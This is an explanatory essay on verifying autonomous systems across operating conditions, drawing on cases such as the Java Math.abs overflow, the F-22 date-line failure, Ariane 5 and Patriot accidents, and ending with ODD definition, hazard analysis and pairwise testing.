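# Verifying autonomous systems across operating conditions when normal behaviour is predictable

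## Predictable, unpredictable and unverified behaviour

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as an autopilot, a delivery robot, a driverless car or a share-trading program. Before people rely on such a system, somebody has to verify that it does what it should. Verification is hard because nobody can list all the conditions the system will operate in. A driverless car may handle a million ordinary junctions and then fail at one where low sun, a puddle and a reversing lorry coincide. People tend to call such a car unpredictable, often wrongly, because it might fail at that junction in the same way every time but never have been tested there.

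Definitions of autonomy differ. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted any system that performs a task on its own once somebody activates it, a definition that includes toasters and thermostats. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, a statement by a working group of the engineers' association IEEE, used a narrower definition, in which people tell the system what to achieve and the system works out how, with little human intervention, in a complex environment. The group calls an assembly-line robot automated rather than autonomous, however sophisticated it is, because the factory controls everything the robot will meet and engineers can therefore predict all its decisions. The narrower definition suits the subject better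 because it covers systems that meet conditions their makers did not arrange.

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation means checking that those requirements are right for the system's intended use. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a car stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. Verifying the car means checking that it does so. Validation means asking whether ten feet is enough, say on an icy hill with a child running into the road, because a car that always meets the requirement could still hurt somebody if the distance is too short.

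Operating conditions are everything about a system's surroundings, inputs and internal state that can change what it does, such as rain, a dirty camera, a nearly full memory or the date. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the written set of conditions in which the system's makers intend it to work. The term comes from the car industry, whose definition covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day limits along with features of the traffic and the road. An ODD might cover only dry motorways in daylight. Writing an ODD doesn't control the actual conditions, so a car can leave its ODD by driving into snow. It can also meet a combination of conditions within the ODD that no one has tried.

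### A program with one wrong answer

In the programming language Java, the function Math.abs removes the minus sign from a negative number, so −7 becomes 7. Java's standard 32-bit whole number can take 4,294,967,296 values, from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest value has no positive counterpart in this range, so for that one input Math.abs returns a negative number. In OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, the record of a change to the language, Java's maintainers called this surprising and easy to overlook, and they added a variant that raises an error instead.

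Error Prone's *MathAbsoluteNegative*, a page of advice from a tool that scans Java code for mistakes, describes how programmers introduce the flaw into real programs by using the function to make random numbers or fingerprints positive. Suppose a programmer assigns customers to ten storage bins by computing a number from each customer's record, taking its absolute value and keeping the last digit. For one such number in 4.3 billion, the absolute value comes out negative and the program tries to use bin −8, which does not exist.

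The program's behaviour at −2,147,483,648 is predictable, because anyone can work it out on paper and the answer never varies. But a tester who tries a million random inputs has only about one chance in 4,300 of hitting that value, and would need nearly three billion to have an even chance. Such testing leaves verification incomplete, because nobody has checked some of the conditions that the program will meet, whether or not anyone could have predicted its behaviour there. A system is unpredictable when nobody can say what it will do in a stated condition, even after studying that condition.

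Incomplete verification calls for more checking. This is easy for the 32-bit function, because a computer running a billion checks a second can test every input in under five seconds. Java's 64-bit version has the same flaw at its own lowest value, but testing every input at that speed would take about 585 years. The flaw is no harder to understand, though, and a tester who thinks of trying the extreme values will find it immediately.

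Scharre drew the same distinction for whole machines. Complex autonomous systems may behave predictably and safely in most conditions, even though nobody can confidently verify their behaviour in all of them, so Scharre considered it a common misunderstanding to call them unpredictable. The lack of verification leads to a loss of control, because operators keep control partly by predicting what the system will do, including when it will fail, and partly by stepping in when it goes wrong. Operators who do not know where a system fails cannot keep it away from those conditions and can only step in afterwards. A steering wheel offers "merely the illusion of control" to an inattentive driver at highway speed in dense traffic.

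### Four kinds of real unpredictability

Some systems behave differently even when operating conditions stay the same. Generative AI is the obvious example, because it picks its output by chance from a range of likely ones. The practitioners in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently and does nothing else. That standard is clearly in tension with a technology that works by probability. Testing can still estimate how often such a system fails. If it fails in one run out of a hundred, a single test will probably miss the failure. A few thousand tests will give a fair idea of the rate, but they won't show which future runs will fail. Somebody still has to decide whether that rate is tolerable for the intended use.

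A system with no randomness can also be unpredictable, because small differences grow. Suppose that any error in measuring the starting point doubles every second. A measurement accurate to one part in a thousand gives a worthless forecast after ten seconds, and a measurement a thousand times better extends the forecast by only ten seconds. Designers often assume smoothness, meaning that small changes in input cause small changes in outcome. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) describes military models that rest on this assumption and warns that it can fail where conditions change abruptly. Where it does fail, a pass in one condition is poor evidence about neighbouring conditions. The practical response is to limit use, either by requiring frequent new measurements or by keeping the system out of places where small errors grow.

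A system that keeps learning after release is no longer the system that its makers checked. Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to the countries discussing such weapons under a United Nations convention, warned that each new task or strategy learned can alter performance, and that learning can alter the algorithm that processes the information. Wallach concluded that retesting a system that never stops changing is impossible. Its owners can freeze the learning and check again before each update, but the system then loses some of the adaptability that people wanted from it, and verification is still incomplete. Leahy and colleagues would like systems to track how far their own changes have weakened the original verification and to alert their users, though they admit that the tracker would itself need to be verified.

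Opaque systems are harder to classify as predictable or unpredictable. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and even its makers may be unable to say why it gives a particular answer. Scharre cited an experiment in which image-recognition networks identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence, in patterns that look to people like static or wavy lines. Any classifier will make some mistakes, but these were so unlike human mistakes that it is hard for a person to guess where the next one will occur. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that much depends on what people connect the network to. A person decides what happens next if an opaque object identifier only advises, but if it steers a weapon that selects its own targets, its errors become mistaken attacks that perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

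*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) analyses mathematically how much an observer can learn about an opaque system by watching it, with a medical AI as an example. The AI has learned the exact effects of two treatments, A and B. In the population it learned from, A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%, so it picks A. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two different internal models of the disease fit all the observations. Under one, A works for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%, while under the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has learned. The observations show only that A's advantage over B is between −0.4 and 0.8, and because this range includes zero, the observer cannot predict which treatment the AI will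 choose.

The result is better if the blood pressure in question was common in the original data, because the range then tends to be narrower and may exclude one of the choices. That guarantee is useful when the excluded choice is the dangerous one. (The theorem assumes an agent that always takes the best action by its own model, an assumption that many real systems don't meet.) More simply, the doctors can run the AI on the records of patients who take both drugs and see what it picks, since opacity undermines inference from one condition to another but does not prevent direct testing. Where nobody can stage the condition in advance, opacity does make the AI unpredictable, and the remedy is to restrict it to patients like those it has already handled. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats predictability and understandability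 as two separate requirements. The medical example suggests why, since a test can establish what the AI picks without explaining the choice.

### What stands in the way of checking everything

In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro (2013) argues that when a designer chooses the goals and the system searches for actions that serve them, examining the system's response to every operating condition is too expensive in complex situations. Ordinary software already fails because it isn't examined this way. In *Today's infrastructure is vulnerable* (2013), an excerpt from the same work, Omohundro recalled the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded shortly after take-off in 1996, at a loss of $500 million. Its software had tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one, which can hold nothing above 32,767. The flaw resembles the one in Java's function and was just as predictable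 to anyone who tried the number. Omohundro's remedy was to use formal methods, mathematical techniques that prove a property for every case a model includes, to create "provably safe but limited" systems, which do less and so leave less to prove.

Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, do not think that more money would make testing complete. The group, which includes the computer scientist David Harel, gave five reasons why a deployed system will always meet conditions that its engineers did not foresee. People will invent new objects after the system ships. Developers skip unlikely events to save time. Successful products are used in places unfamiliar to the developers. Variables combine in exponentially many ways, and attackers look for what the developers overlooked. Some of these reasons repeat Omohundro's point about cost, but however much engineers spend,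 they cannot test a system against a vehicle that somebody will design in ten years' time.

Marron and colleagues call an object or event unexpected when the system has no category for it, or has one but cannot match the object or event to it at run time. They advise building in general rules for a first encounter, such as slowing down when the system cannot make out what is happening. With such rules, a machine's response can be predictable even when the world is not. If a car slows for everything it fails to classify, engineers can verify that rule in advance by testing it with any unfamiliar object. But the rule depends on the system recognising that it cannot classify something. A network that is 99.6% sure that a patch of static is an animal has found a category for it, so the rule is never applied.

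Wallach comes closest to contradicting Scharre. Wallach's statement describes autonomous systems as complex adaptive systems, which occasionally act unpredictably, pass tipping points and can show properties that are difficult or impossible to explain. Only the laws of physics are absolutely predictable, so predictability is otherwise a matter of degree. Yet the causes of failure Wallach lists are human error, design flaws, accidents that are nobody's fault, misjudged odds, and rare events that nobody recognised as possible. Most of these are conditions that somebody left unchecked. Wallach also held that only exhaustive testing could settle whether such a system will misbehave, which makes sense only if its behaviour would show up in a test and stay the same afterwards.

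Wallach and Scharre were therefore mostly describing the same problem under different names, except in the case of learning systems. Neither thought that testing could eliminate the risk, but they favoured different policies. Wallach wanted a broad prohibition of autonomous weapons. He pointed out that every corrected error or added feature can change a system's behaviour and so requires another round of testing, and that no military could pay for all of it. Scharre preferred to keep a person in the loop wherever possible and asked militaries to weigh the remaining risk.

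Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, made the stronger claim that completely accurate verification is impossible even in theory. The main argument is that any checker can make mistakes, so each checker needs another checker, without end. More checking raises confidence, but never to 100%. This is correct, but as Yampolskiy says, it applies equally to published mathematics and all other software. It therefore gives no special reason to distrust autonomous systems. It also does little to weaken Omohundro's plan for building safe systems in stages, which aims at high confidence rather than certainty.

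The later paper *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that nobody can predict exactly what a system smarter than any person will do, because a person who could always predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be just as smart. The argument does not rule out prediction by running the program, since someone with a copy can run it to learn its decision in a given condition. Even if the conclusion holds, it applies only to exact actions. In one of Yampolskiy's own examples, the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, but they knew that it would try to win. They could also have checked that it never made an illegal move. Many safety requirements are similar, in that they forbid certain outcomes and allow everything else.

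Yampolskiy also drew on Rice's theorem, which established in 1953 that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem but reply that engineers need not verify arbitrary programs, because they can build one from parts with proven properties. They add that if a program always finishes and its input has a fixed length of L bits, it has only 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs, so a tester could in principle try them all. For Java's function, L is 32. For a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots, L is 10,000, and the number of possible inputs has 3,011 digits. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, goes further and disputes that Rice's theorem settles the matter for traits of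 machines in general.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, restates the impossibility case but accepts that a fixed, finite system can be verified at one moment, though this may take an infeasible amount of computation. No algorithm can determine, for self-modifying systems in general, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. Self-modification is the most extreme form of learning after release, and the proposed solution is again to limit the system, since a lasting certificate is available only once its behaviour has stopped evolving.

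### Predictable in principle, unpredictable in practice

One way to tell an unchecked condition from an unpredictable system is to recreate the condition and see whether the system does the same thing again, but the result depends on how precisely the condition is described. Omohundro's list of software disasters includes the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, which cut off some 50 million people at a cost of $6 billion. Omohundro traced it to a race condition in alarm software, a flaw that appears only when parts of a program happen to run in the wrong order. An engineer who replayed the same alarms without reproducing the exact timing might see nothing wrong and call the fault random, even though it would appear every time the timing was matched. Much of the randomness in software can also be reproduced. The random numbers come from a formula and a starting value,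 so anyone who records the starting value can usually repeat the run.

Driverless cars pose the difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose that a car's operational design domain (ODD) includes pedestrians crossing at dusk, and that the car stops for 99 out of 100 of them. The car looks slightly random if we know only the ODD's written description of the conditions. Its behaviour may be completely fixed by the exact pixels from its camera, but ODDs don't describe conditions in that much detail.

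Researchers use the term "predictability" loosely. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) borrows the phrase "predictability problem" from earlier work by Taddeo and colleagues. It refers to the difficulty of anticipating what an AI system will do in service, even when the system functions as designed. According to the paper, unpredictability may be inherent in language models, but thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. Both statements can be true if "unpredictability" covers ignorance as well as chance. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts mechanical systems, which typically fail in repeatable ways, with AI systems, whose failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate. Testers can study how failures depend on context. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) began by asking online workers what understanding and predicting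 an AI system meant to them. It distinguishes epistemic predictability, which concerns knowledge, from aleatory predictability, which concerns chance, and acknowledges that its categories partly overlap.

Designers have to act on what they know before release. Scharre recounts that eight F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line. The line's location was well known, and any of the people who had tested the aircraft could have predicted the failure, but it took them completely by surprise. An unchecked operating condition therefore deserves much the same caution as an unpredictable system, and operators do best to avoid it. A successful check can lift that restriction. If the system fails by chance, however, further tests will only measure how often it fails.

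## How complexity hides where a system fails

Designers can know quite accurately how often a system fails and still have little idea under which conditions it fails. Suppose that thirty things affect a driverless car's behaviour and that each has two settings, such as a wet or a dry road, which makes 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. If the car fails in one combination out of every 10,000, a million tests on randomly chosen combinations would find about a hundred failures, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 20%. But the car would fail in about 107,000 combinations, and its engineers would have seen only about a hundred of them.

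Many failures can share a cause, so one repair might remove thousands of them. But each additional condition with two possible values doubles the number of combinations.

### More states than anyone can test

Engineers call this growth state-space explosion. A state is one complete combination of everything that can affect what the system does next. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), Sparrow, Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government, describe how this growth affects military testing. Their definition of the state includes the current inputs, the contents of memory, the mission and the possible courses of action. Autonomous systems are especially prone to the problem because they build a model of their surroundings and work out possible actions for themselves, whereas simpler machines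 pick from a fixed list. The number of states grows faster still when a system shares its decisions with a person.

Random sampling worked in the car example only because every combination counted equally. On real roads, some combinations occur daily and others once in ten years, and Sparrow and colleagues expect that testers of autonomous systems won't know those frequencies. They conclude that nobody can test even a representative sample. That seems too strong for a shuttle bus on a fixed route, because its owner can record the conditions it encounters, but it is plausible for a military robot being sent to an unfamiliar battlefield.

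Finding a failure doesn't reveal its cause. Sparrow and colleagues mention two crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a stationary fire engine at 60 miles an hour. The software might have failed to detect the fire engine, misjudged what it was doing or chosen the wrong response. Until engineers know which, they cannot tell how many untested conditions would lead to the same failure.

Similarly, the error rate of a system's code doesn't show which lines contain the errors that matter. In 2016 Scharre gave an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, which rigorous testing had in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. Both figures come from *Code Complete*, Steve McConnell's 2004 programming handbook, so they describe software written more than twenty years ago. According to Time magazine, the F-22 fighter had 1.7 million lines of code. Even at the lower rates, that implies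 between 170 and 850 errors, though most would probably never matter. Scharre notes that NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's software, but that program had only about 500,000 lines, and he thought the labour involved would be unfeasible for programs with many millions.

### Features that work alone and fail together

Parts without errors can still fail in combination. Engineers call it feature interaction when two functions each meet their own requirements but together produce a result that nobody wanted. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, gives an example from the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Testers who tried one radar at a time would not have seen this false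 track.

A deadlier example may be the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, gave the airliner the track number 4474. Aegis may then have automatically switched the airliner to 4131, a number another ship had entered, and given 4474 to a US Navy plane that was landing on an aircraft carrier. When the crew asked for an update on 4474, they would have received data about the descending Navy plane, although the airliner was climbing. It makes sense for ships to agree on one number per aircraft and to reuse free numbers, but doing both without an alert was dangerous. Ding also reports a simpler explanation, that the crew misread the falling distance to the airliner as a falling altitude.

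A recent recall of driverless cars that passed stopped school buses showed that civilian products have such conflicts too. It can be hard to tell which feature caused the problem. In *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) compare the task to working out which players' behaviour wins or loses a team's football matches.

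### The F-22s at the date line

The F-22 failure that Scharre described happened on 10 February 2007, Hawaiian time, during the fighter's first overseas deployment. Scharre counted eight aircraft, a figure that probably comes from a CNN interview, reproduced in *That Deaf, Dumb, and Blind Jet* (2007), in which the presenter mentioned both six and eight. According to a clearer account from an Air Force spokesman in Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch*, twelve jets were flying from Hawaii to Okinawa when the navigation systems of six malfunctioned, and the whole squadron turned back.

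Nobody outside the programme knows exactly what went wrong. The Register's *US Superfighter software glitch fixed* (2007) blamed the switch in longitude from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east. Programs often store western longitudes as negative numbers, so a jet crossing the date line can appear to jump 360 degrees, from −180 to +180. Time magazine instead blamed the change of date, because satellite navigation depends on exact times and dates. When FlightGlobal asked about the date line, the Air Force confirmed a navigation software problem but withheld the details for security reasons. The timing fits a fault at the date line, which lies roughly 30% of the way from Hawaii to Okinawa. According to Time, the first anomalies appeared about a third of the way through the flight.

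The planned route crossed the International Date Line, but nobody had checked how the aircraft's software would respond. A ground test could have covered both explanations, the jump in longitude and the change of date. Engineers could have connected the aircraft's computers, fed them simulated positions from 179 degrees west to 179 degrees east, and let the date change on the way. They could have designed this test from the planned route without knowing about the flaw.

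The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) reports that several pilots tried and failed to restart their systems, then followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, had a software patch within 48 hours, and the Air Force installed it on all of its roughly 87 F-22s. Some faults do come to light only when people fly the aircraft, as one Air Force colonel remarked, but this was hardly one of them.

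The effort needed to repair a flaw is a poor guide to the harm it could have done. *Software issues force Raptors to turn back* (Cole, 2007) reports that the general in charge called the software flaw that turned the Raptors back "a minor issue". The repair was minor, but Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force general, told CNN that the pilots had also lost the instruments that show whether an aircraft is level, and that they could have been in real trouble in bad weather or without the tankers.

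### What Ariane 5 inherited

The oversized number that destroyed Ariane 5 in 1996 came from software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces it to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement. Part of the unit's software aligned its sensors before launch and served no purpose after liftoff. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch team could restart it without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

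The alignment software calculated a value that depended on horizontal velocity. Engineers had searched the code for calculations that might overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these values were either physically limited or well within the safe range. This was true of the velocity-dependent value on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value grew too large about 30 seconds after lift-off.

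The backup unit shut down first. The active unit, which ran identical software, shut down about a twentieth of a second later and sent diagnostic data to the main computer. The computer interpreted this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up.

The project's engineers knew the trajectory, and some knew that the variable was unprotected, but nobody had connected the two facts. The partners had even agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board said that engineers could have exposed the fault on the ground by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The project had simulated many complete flights, but with software stand-ins for the two units. It had earlier planned to include the real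 units but dropped that plan in 1992, partly because the test signals could not match the precision of the real sensors. The Board accepted such reasons as technically valid but thought it better to give up some accuracy and test the real equipment. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the whole failure.

Testing the unit more thoroughly against its specification would not have saved the rocket, because the unit stopped its processor after the error, as the specification required for any error of this kind. The failure was therefore as much in validation as in verification. The requirement suited a random hardware fault, where a healthy backup takes over, but it was useless against a design error present in both units. The Board objected to the view that software is correct "until it is shown to be at fault", and wanted engineers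 to assume it is faulty until shown to be correct. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to follow the Board's recommendations, including running real trajectories on the unit's electronics.

Sparrow and colleagues warn that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same ways, so a whole force could fail at once. The six F-22s were nearly an example of this.

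### Split knowledge and risky repairs

Several companies had jointly decided to leave some of Ariane's variables unprotected. Their reasons did not appear in the source code, and were recorded among so many documents that outside reviewers had little chance of questioning them. Nobody had hidden anything deliberately. In a large project, knowledge is divided among many people, who can miss a flaw if noticing it requires combining what two of them know.

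In 1991 a Patriot system failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The system's software tracked missiles less precisely the longer the computer ran without a restart. Ding reports that technical specialists knew about this and had written a correction, but nobody hurried to install it because they doubted that crews would leave the computer on for so long. The crews knew how long they left it on, so someone who combined their knowledge with the specialists' could have prevented the failure without further testing, or at least advised the crews to restart more often.

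Fixing one failure can create another. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed both crew members. Scharre relates that Patriot crews then kept their systems on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, another battery reported a missile that did not exist. To prepare, its operator switched it from standby to ready, but the battery was set to fire automatically, so this amounted to an order to fire. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Keeping the battery on standby was a sensible precaution, but it left the battery one switch away from firing, and the operator either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

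### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents whatever their owners do. Complexity lets parts affect one another in ways nobody expects. Tight coupling leaves no slack between the parts, so a failure spreads before anyone can understand it.

Scharre retells Perrow's main example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. A second valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve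 and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the open one. Each fault was ordinary and preventable, but that particular combination was harder to predict.

Other researchers replied by studying organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They found people who constantly worried about failure, trained all the time, learned from mistakes and let experienced staff on the spot make decisions. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reprints the political scientist Scott Sagan's comparison of this high-reliability school with Perrow's. High-reliability researchers recommend backups, but Perrow's followers object that backups add interactions and encourage people to take risks. High-reliability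 researchers also trust organisations to learn through practice and simulation, while Perrow's followers reply that nobody can rehearse an event that nobody has imagined, and that organisations distort their own accident reports.

Perrow's side is more convincing about backups if the backups are identical, as Ariane's were. The F-22 case partly supports the optimists about learning from failure, since the Air Force repaired its whole fleet after one incident in which nobody died. However, UNIDIR doubts that a good safety culture will make autonomous weapons much safer when they operate largely beyond human oversight. The high-reliability approach relies on people who notice that something is wrong and have time to act.

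Ding objects that both schools start too late, once a military is already using the system, and blames the way militaries buy software. In the usual "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements first, contractors build to them, and the people who will use the system try it near the end, when changing the design costs too much. On the *Vincennes*, the Aegis display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued furiously in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this, but lost. In 2017, the crew of the destroyer *John S. McCain* became confused about which station controlled the ship, and it hit a tanker, killing ten sailors. The Navy surveyed its crews about the touch-screen controls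 only after the collision, and learned that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical ones.

For contrast, Ding describes software that the Air Force developed with constant user feedback. The Air Force relied on it to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, and when the number of flights overloaded it, the developers fixed it within 12 hours.

The accident histories persuasively show where particular flaws came from, but they are weaker support for a general theory because Ding examines three accidents and one success and does not count the waterfall projects that never led to an accident. Ding acknowledges that the causes overlap, that Kabul was a single mission, and that the second Patriot shooting, with its false missile track, fits Perrow's theory best.

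Ariane 5 fits Ding's account better than Perrow's. The rocket was tightly coupled, but it was brought down by one wrong assumption dating from decisions made years before the launch, not by a chain of separate faults. The F-22 is harder to place, because the Air Force never explained how the flaw got into the software. State-space explosion explains little about either case. Billions of combinations may have gone untested, but each machine failed the first time it flew in conditions its owners had planned for it. Testers would have caught both flaws by working through the intended journey. Perrow's argument is stronger for failures like Three Mile Island, where the combination identified in hindsight had looked no more dangerous beforehand than countless others.

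### The price of capability

A simple system fails as soon as conditions leave its narrow limits, though trained operators usually know where those limits are. Added complexity lets a system cope with more conditions but makes its behaviour in any one of them harder for operators to predict, which is why Scharre called it "a double-edged sword". In cars, anti-lock brakes compare a reading from an easily understood sensor with a threshold, and ordinary testing is enough for them. Sparrow and colleagues expect exhaustive testing to become impossible at some point as manufacturers add sensors and let software combine their readings to steer, accelerate and brake.

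Giving a machine a person's job also adds ways to fail that the person used to prevent. Militaries have rarely needed to test whether a driver will avoid doing something absurd, because they could rely on the driver's training and common sense. They do have to test an autonomous vehicle for this. Shepperd described a related problem with the F-22. In older aircraft, cables ran directly from the stick to the control surfaces, but in the F-22 everything went through computers, so a navigation fault could also disable the fuel systems and some of the radios.

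Running the alignment software in flight made Ariane 5 more complex without any benefit. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that no software function should run in flight unless the flight needs it. This advice is easy to follow and widely applicable, but it can't remove complexity that a system needs. A self-driving car in a city has to handle rain, cyclists and roadworks, sometimes all at once. Its engineers can't test every combination, so they have to choose which to try, for example by making sure that every pair of conditions occurs together in at least one test.

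## Choosing which operating conditions to test

Engineers need a list of operating conditions before they can test every pair. They first define the operational design domain (ODD) in measurable attributes. Then they look for hazards, turn the hazards into requirements, divide each condition into a few classes, and finally choose combinations. The early stages matter most because a condition missing from the list won't be tested.

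### Describing the domain

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out a format for describing the ODD of a road vehicle under three main headings. Scenery covers what stays in place, such as lanes, junctions, road surfaces and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

The boundaries of an operational design domain (ODD) have to be objective. Testers can measure whether less than 2.5 millimetres of rain falls in an hour, but they may disagree about what counts as light rain. An entry can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another. For example, an ODD might allow 80 km/h on dry roads but only 60 km/h on wet ones.

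ISO distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions where the vehicle will work. A shuttle bus's ODD may exclude snow, but if the route is in Oslo, the target domain includes it. The bus then needs a simpler fallback behaviour, such as pulling over and stopping. ISO concedes that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain. It therefore calls for tests inside the ODD, at its boundary and outside it, partly to check that nobody can misuse the system in conditions its makers never intended.

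The format mostly describes a vehicle's surroundings, and ISO covers the vehicle's internal condition only in an optional annex. That could be a serious omission. The Patriot system at Dhahran failed because its computer had run too long without a restart, and a description of terrain, weather or traffic would not have included that.

### From hazards to requirements

A car with no broken parts can still cause harm if its specification was inadequate or its sensors and software were not good enough for the conditions. Another standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers hazards of this kind and sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. A pedestrian crossing in daylight might be a known, safe scenario, and a pedestrian in dark clothes at night a known, hazardous one, at least until engineers improve the camera. The most troublesome scenarios are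 both hazardous and unknown, so nobody can give a current example.

According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the car industry standards body ASAM, engineers have to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones. Hazard analysis helps by making more scenarios known.

One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts use it to look for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. For example, to analyse a car's automatic emergency braking, they first name the losses they want to prevent, in this case deaths and injuries, and the hazards that could lead to them. The car might get too close to a pedestrian to stop in time, or slow so abruptly that the driver behind cannot. Next they draw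 the control loop, in which a camera and a radar detect what is ahead, wheel sensors measure speed, software decides whether to brake, and the driver can override the software with the accelerator.

The analysts then consider four ways in which the command to brake could be unsafe:

- The software doesn't brake, although a pedestrian is in the car's path.
- It brakes hard for a shadow, with a lorry close behind.
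- It brakes for the pedestrian, but too late.
- It brakes in time but lets go too soon, perhaps because a child has dropped out of the camera's view below the bonnet.

Finally, they look for causes. Braking might come too late because of low sun, a parked van that hides the pedestrian, a dirty lens, or software that first took the pedestrian for something else. On a wet road or with worn tyres, even a normally timed braking command could come too late. Each cause is a condition to test, and an ODD that covers only roads, weather and traffic would omit the lens and the tyres.

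The analysts can now write requirements. One might be that at up to 60 km/h, on wet or dry roads, by day or night, the car stops at least a metre short of a pedestrian standing in its lane. Another might limit how often the car brakes hard when the road is clear. These requirements conflict because software that brakes for every doubtful shape will also brake for more shadows, so engineers need to check both under the same conditions.

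STPA is suited to finding failures like that of Ariane 5, whose navigation unit shut down as its specification required. But it does not guarantee that the analysts have thought of every cause.

### Dividing conditions into classes

Speed, light and rainfall can take too many values to test them all, so engineers divide each range into classes and test one or two values from each. They assume that if the system works for one value in a class, it works for the whole class.

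This assumption can hide failures. Suppose that at night the car's camera recognises a pedestrian 40 metres away and the brakes reduce speed by 7 metres per second every second. Ignoring any delay, the stopping distance in metres is v²/14, where v is the speed in metres per second. A tester who treats 60 to 90 km/h as one class and tests only at 75 km/h finds that the car stops in about 31 metres, and passes the whole class. But the car needs about 45 metres to stop from 90 km/h, and it would hit the pedestrian at any speed above about 85 km/h.

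Testing at both ends of the class would have exposed this failure, because stopping distance rises steadily with speed. But testing the ends is not always enough. The limit that mattered on Ariane 5 came from the software, so it could have fallen in the middle of any class of velocities that a tester chose from knowledge of rockets alone. Engineers should therefore look for thresholds in the software as well as in the world, which is hard when the software is a neural network.

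### Covering every pair

Combinatorial testing picks a small set of tests that together include every combination of any two conditions, or any three or more. Consider a road that is dry or wet, by day or by night, and empty or crowded. There are eight full combinations, but four tests include every pair:

| Test | Road | Light | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Empty |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Crowded |
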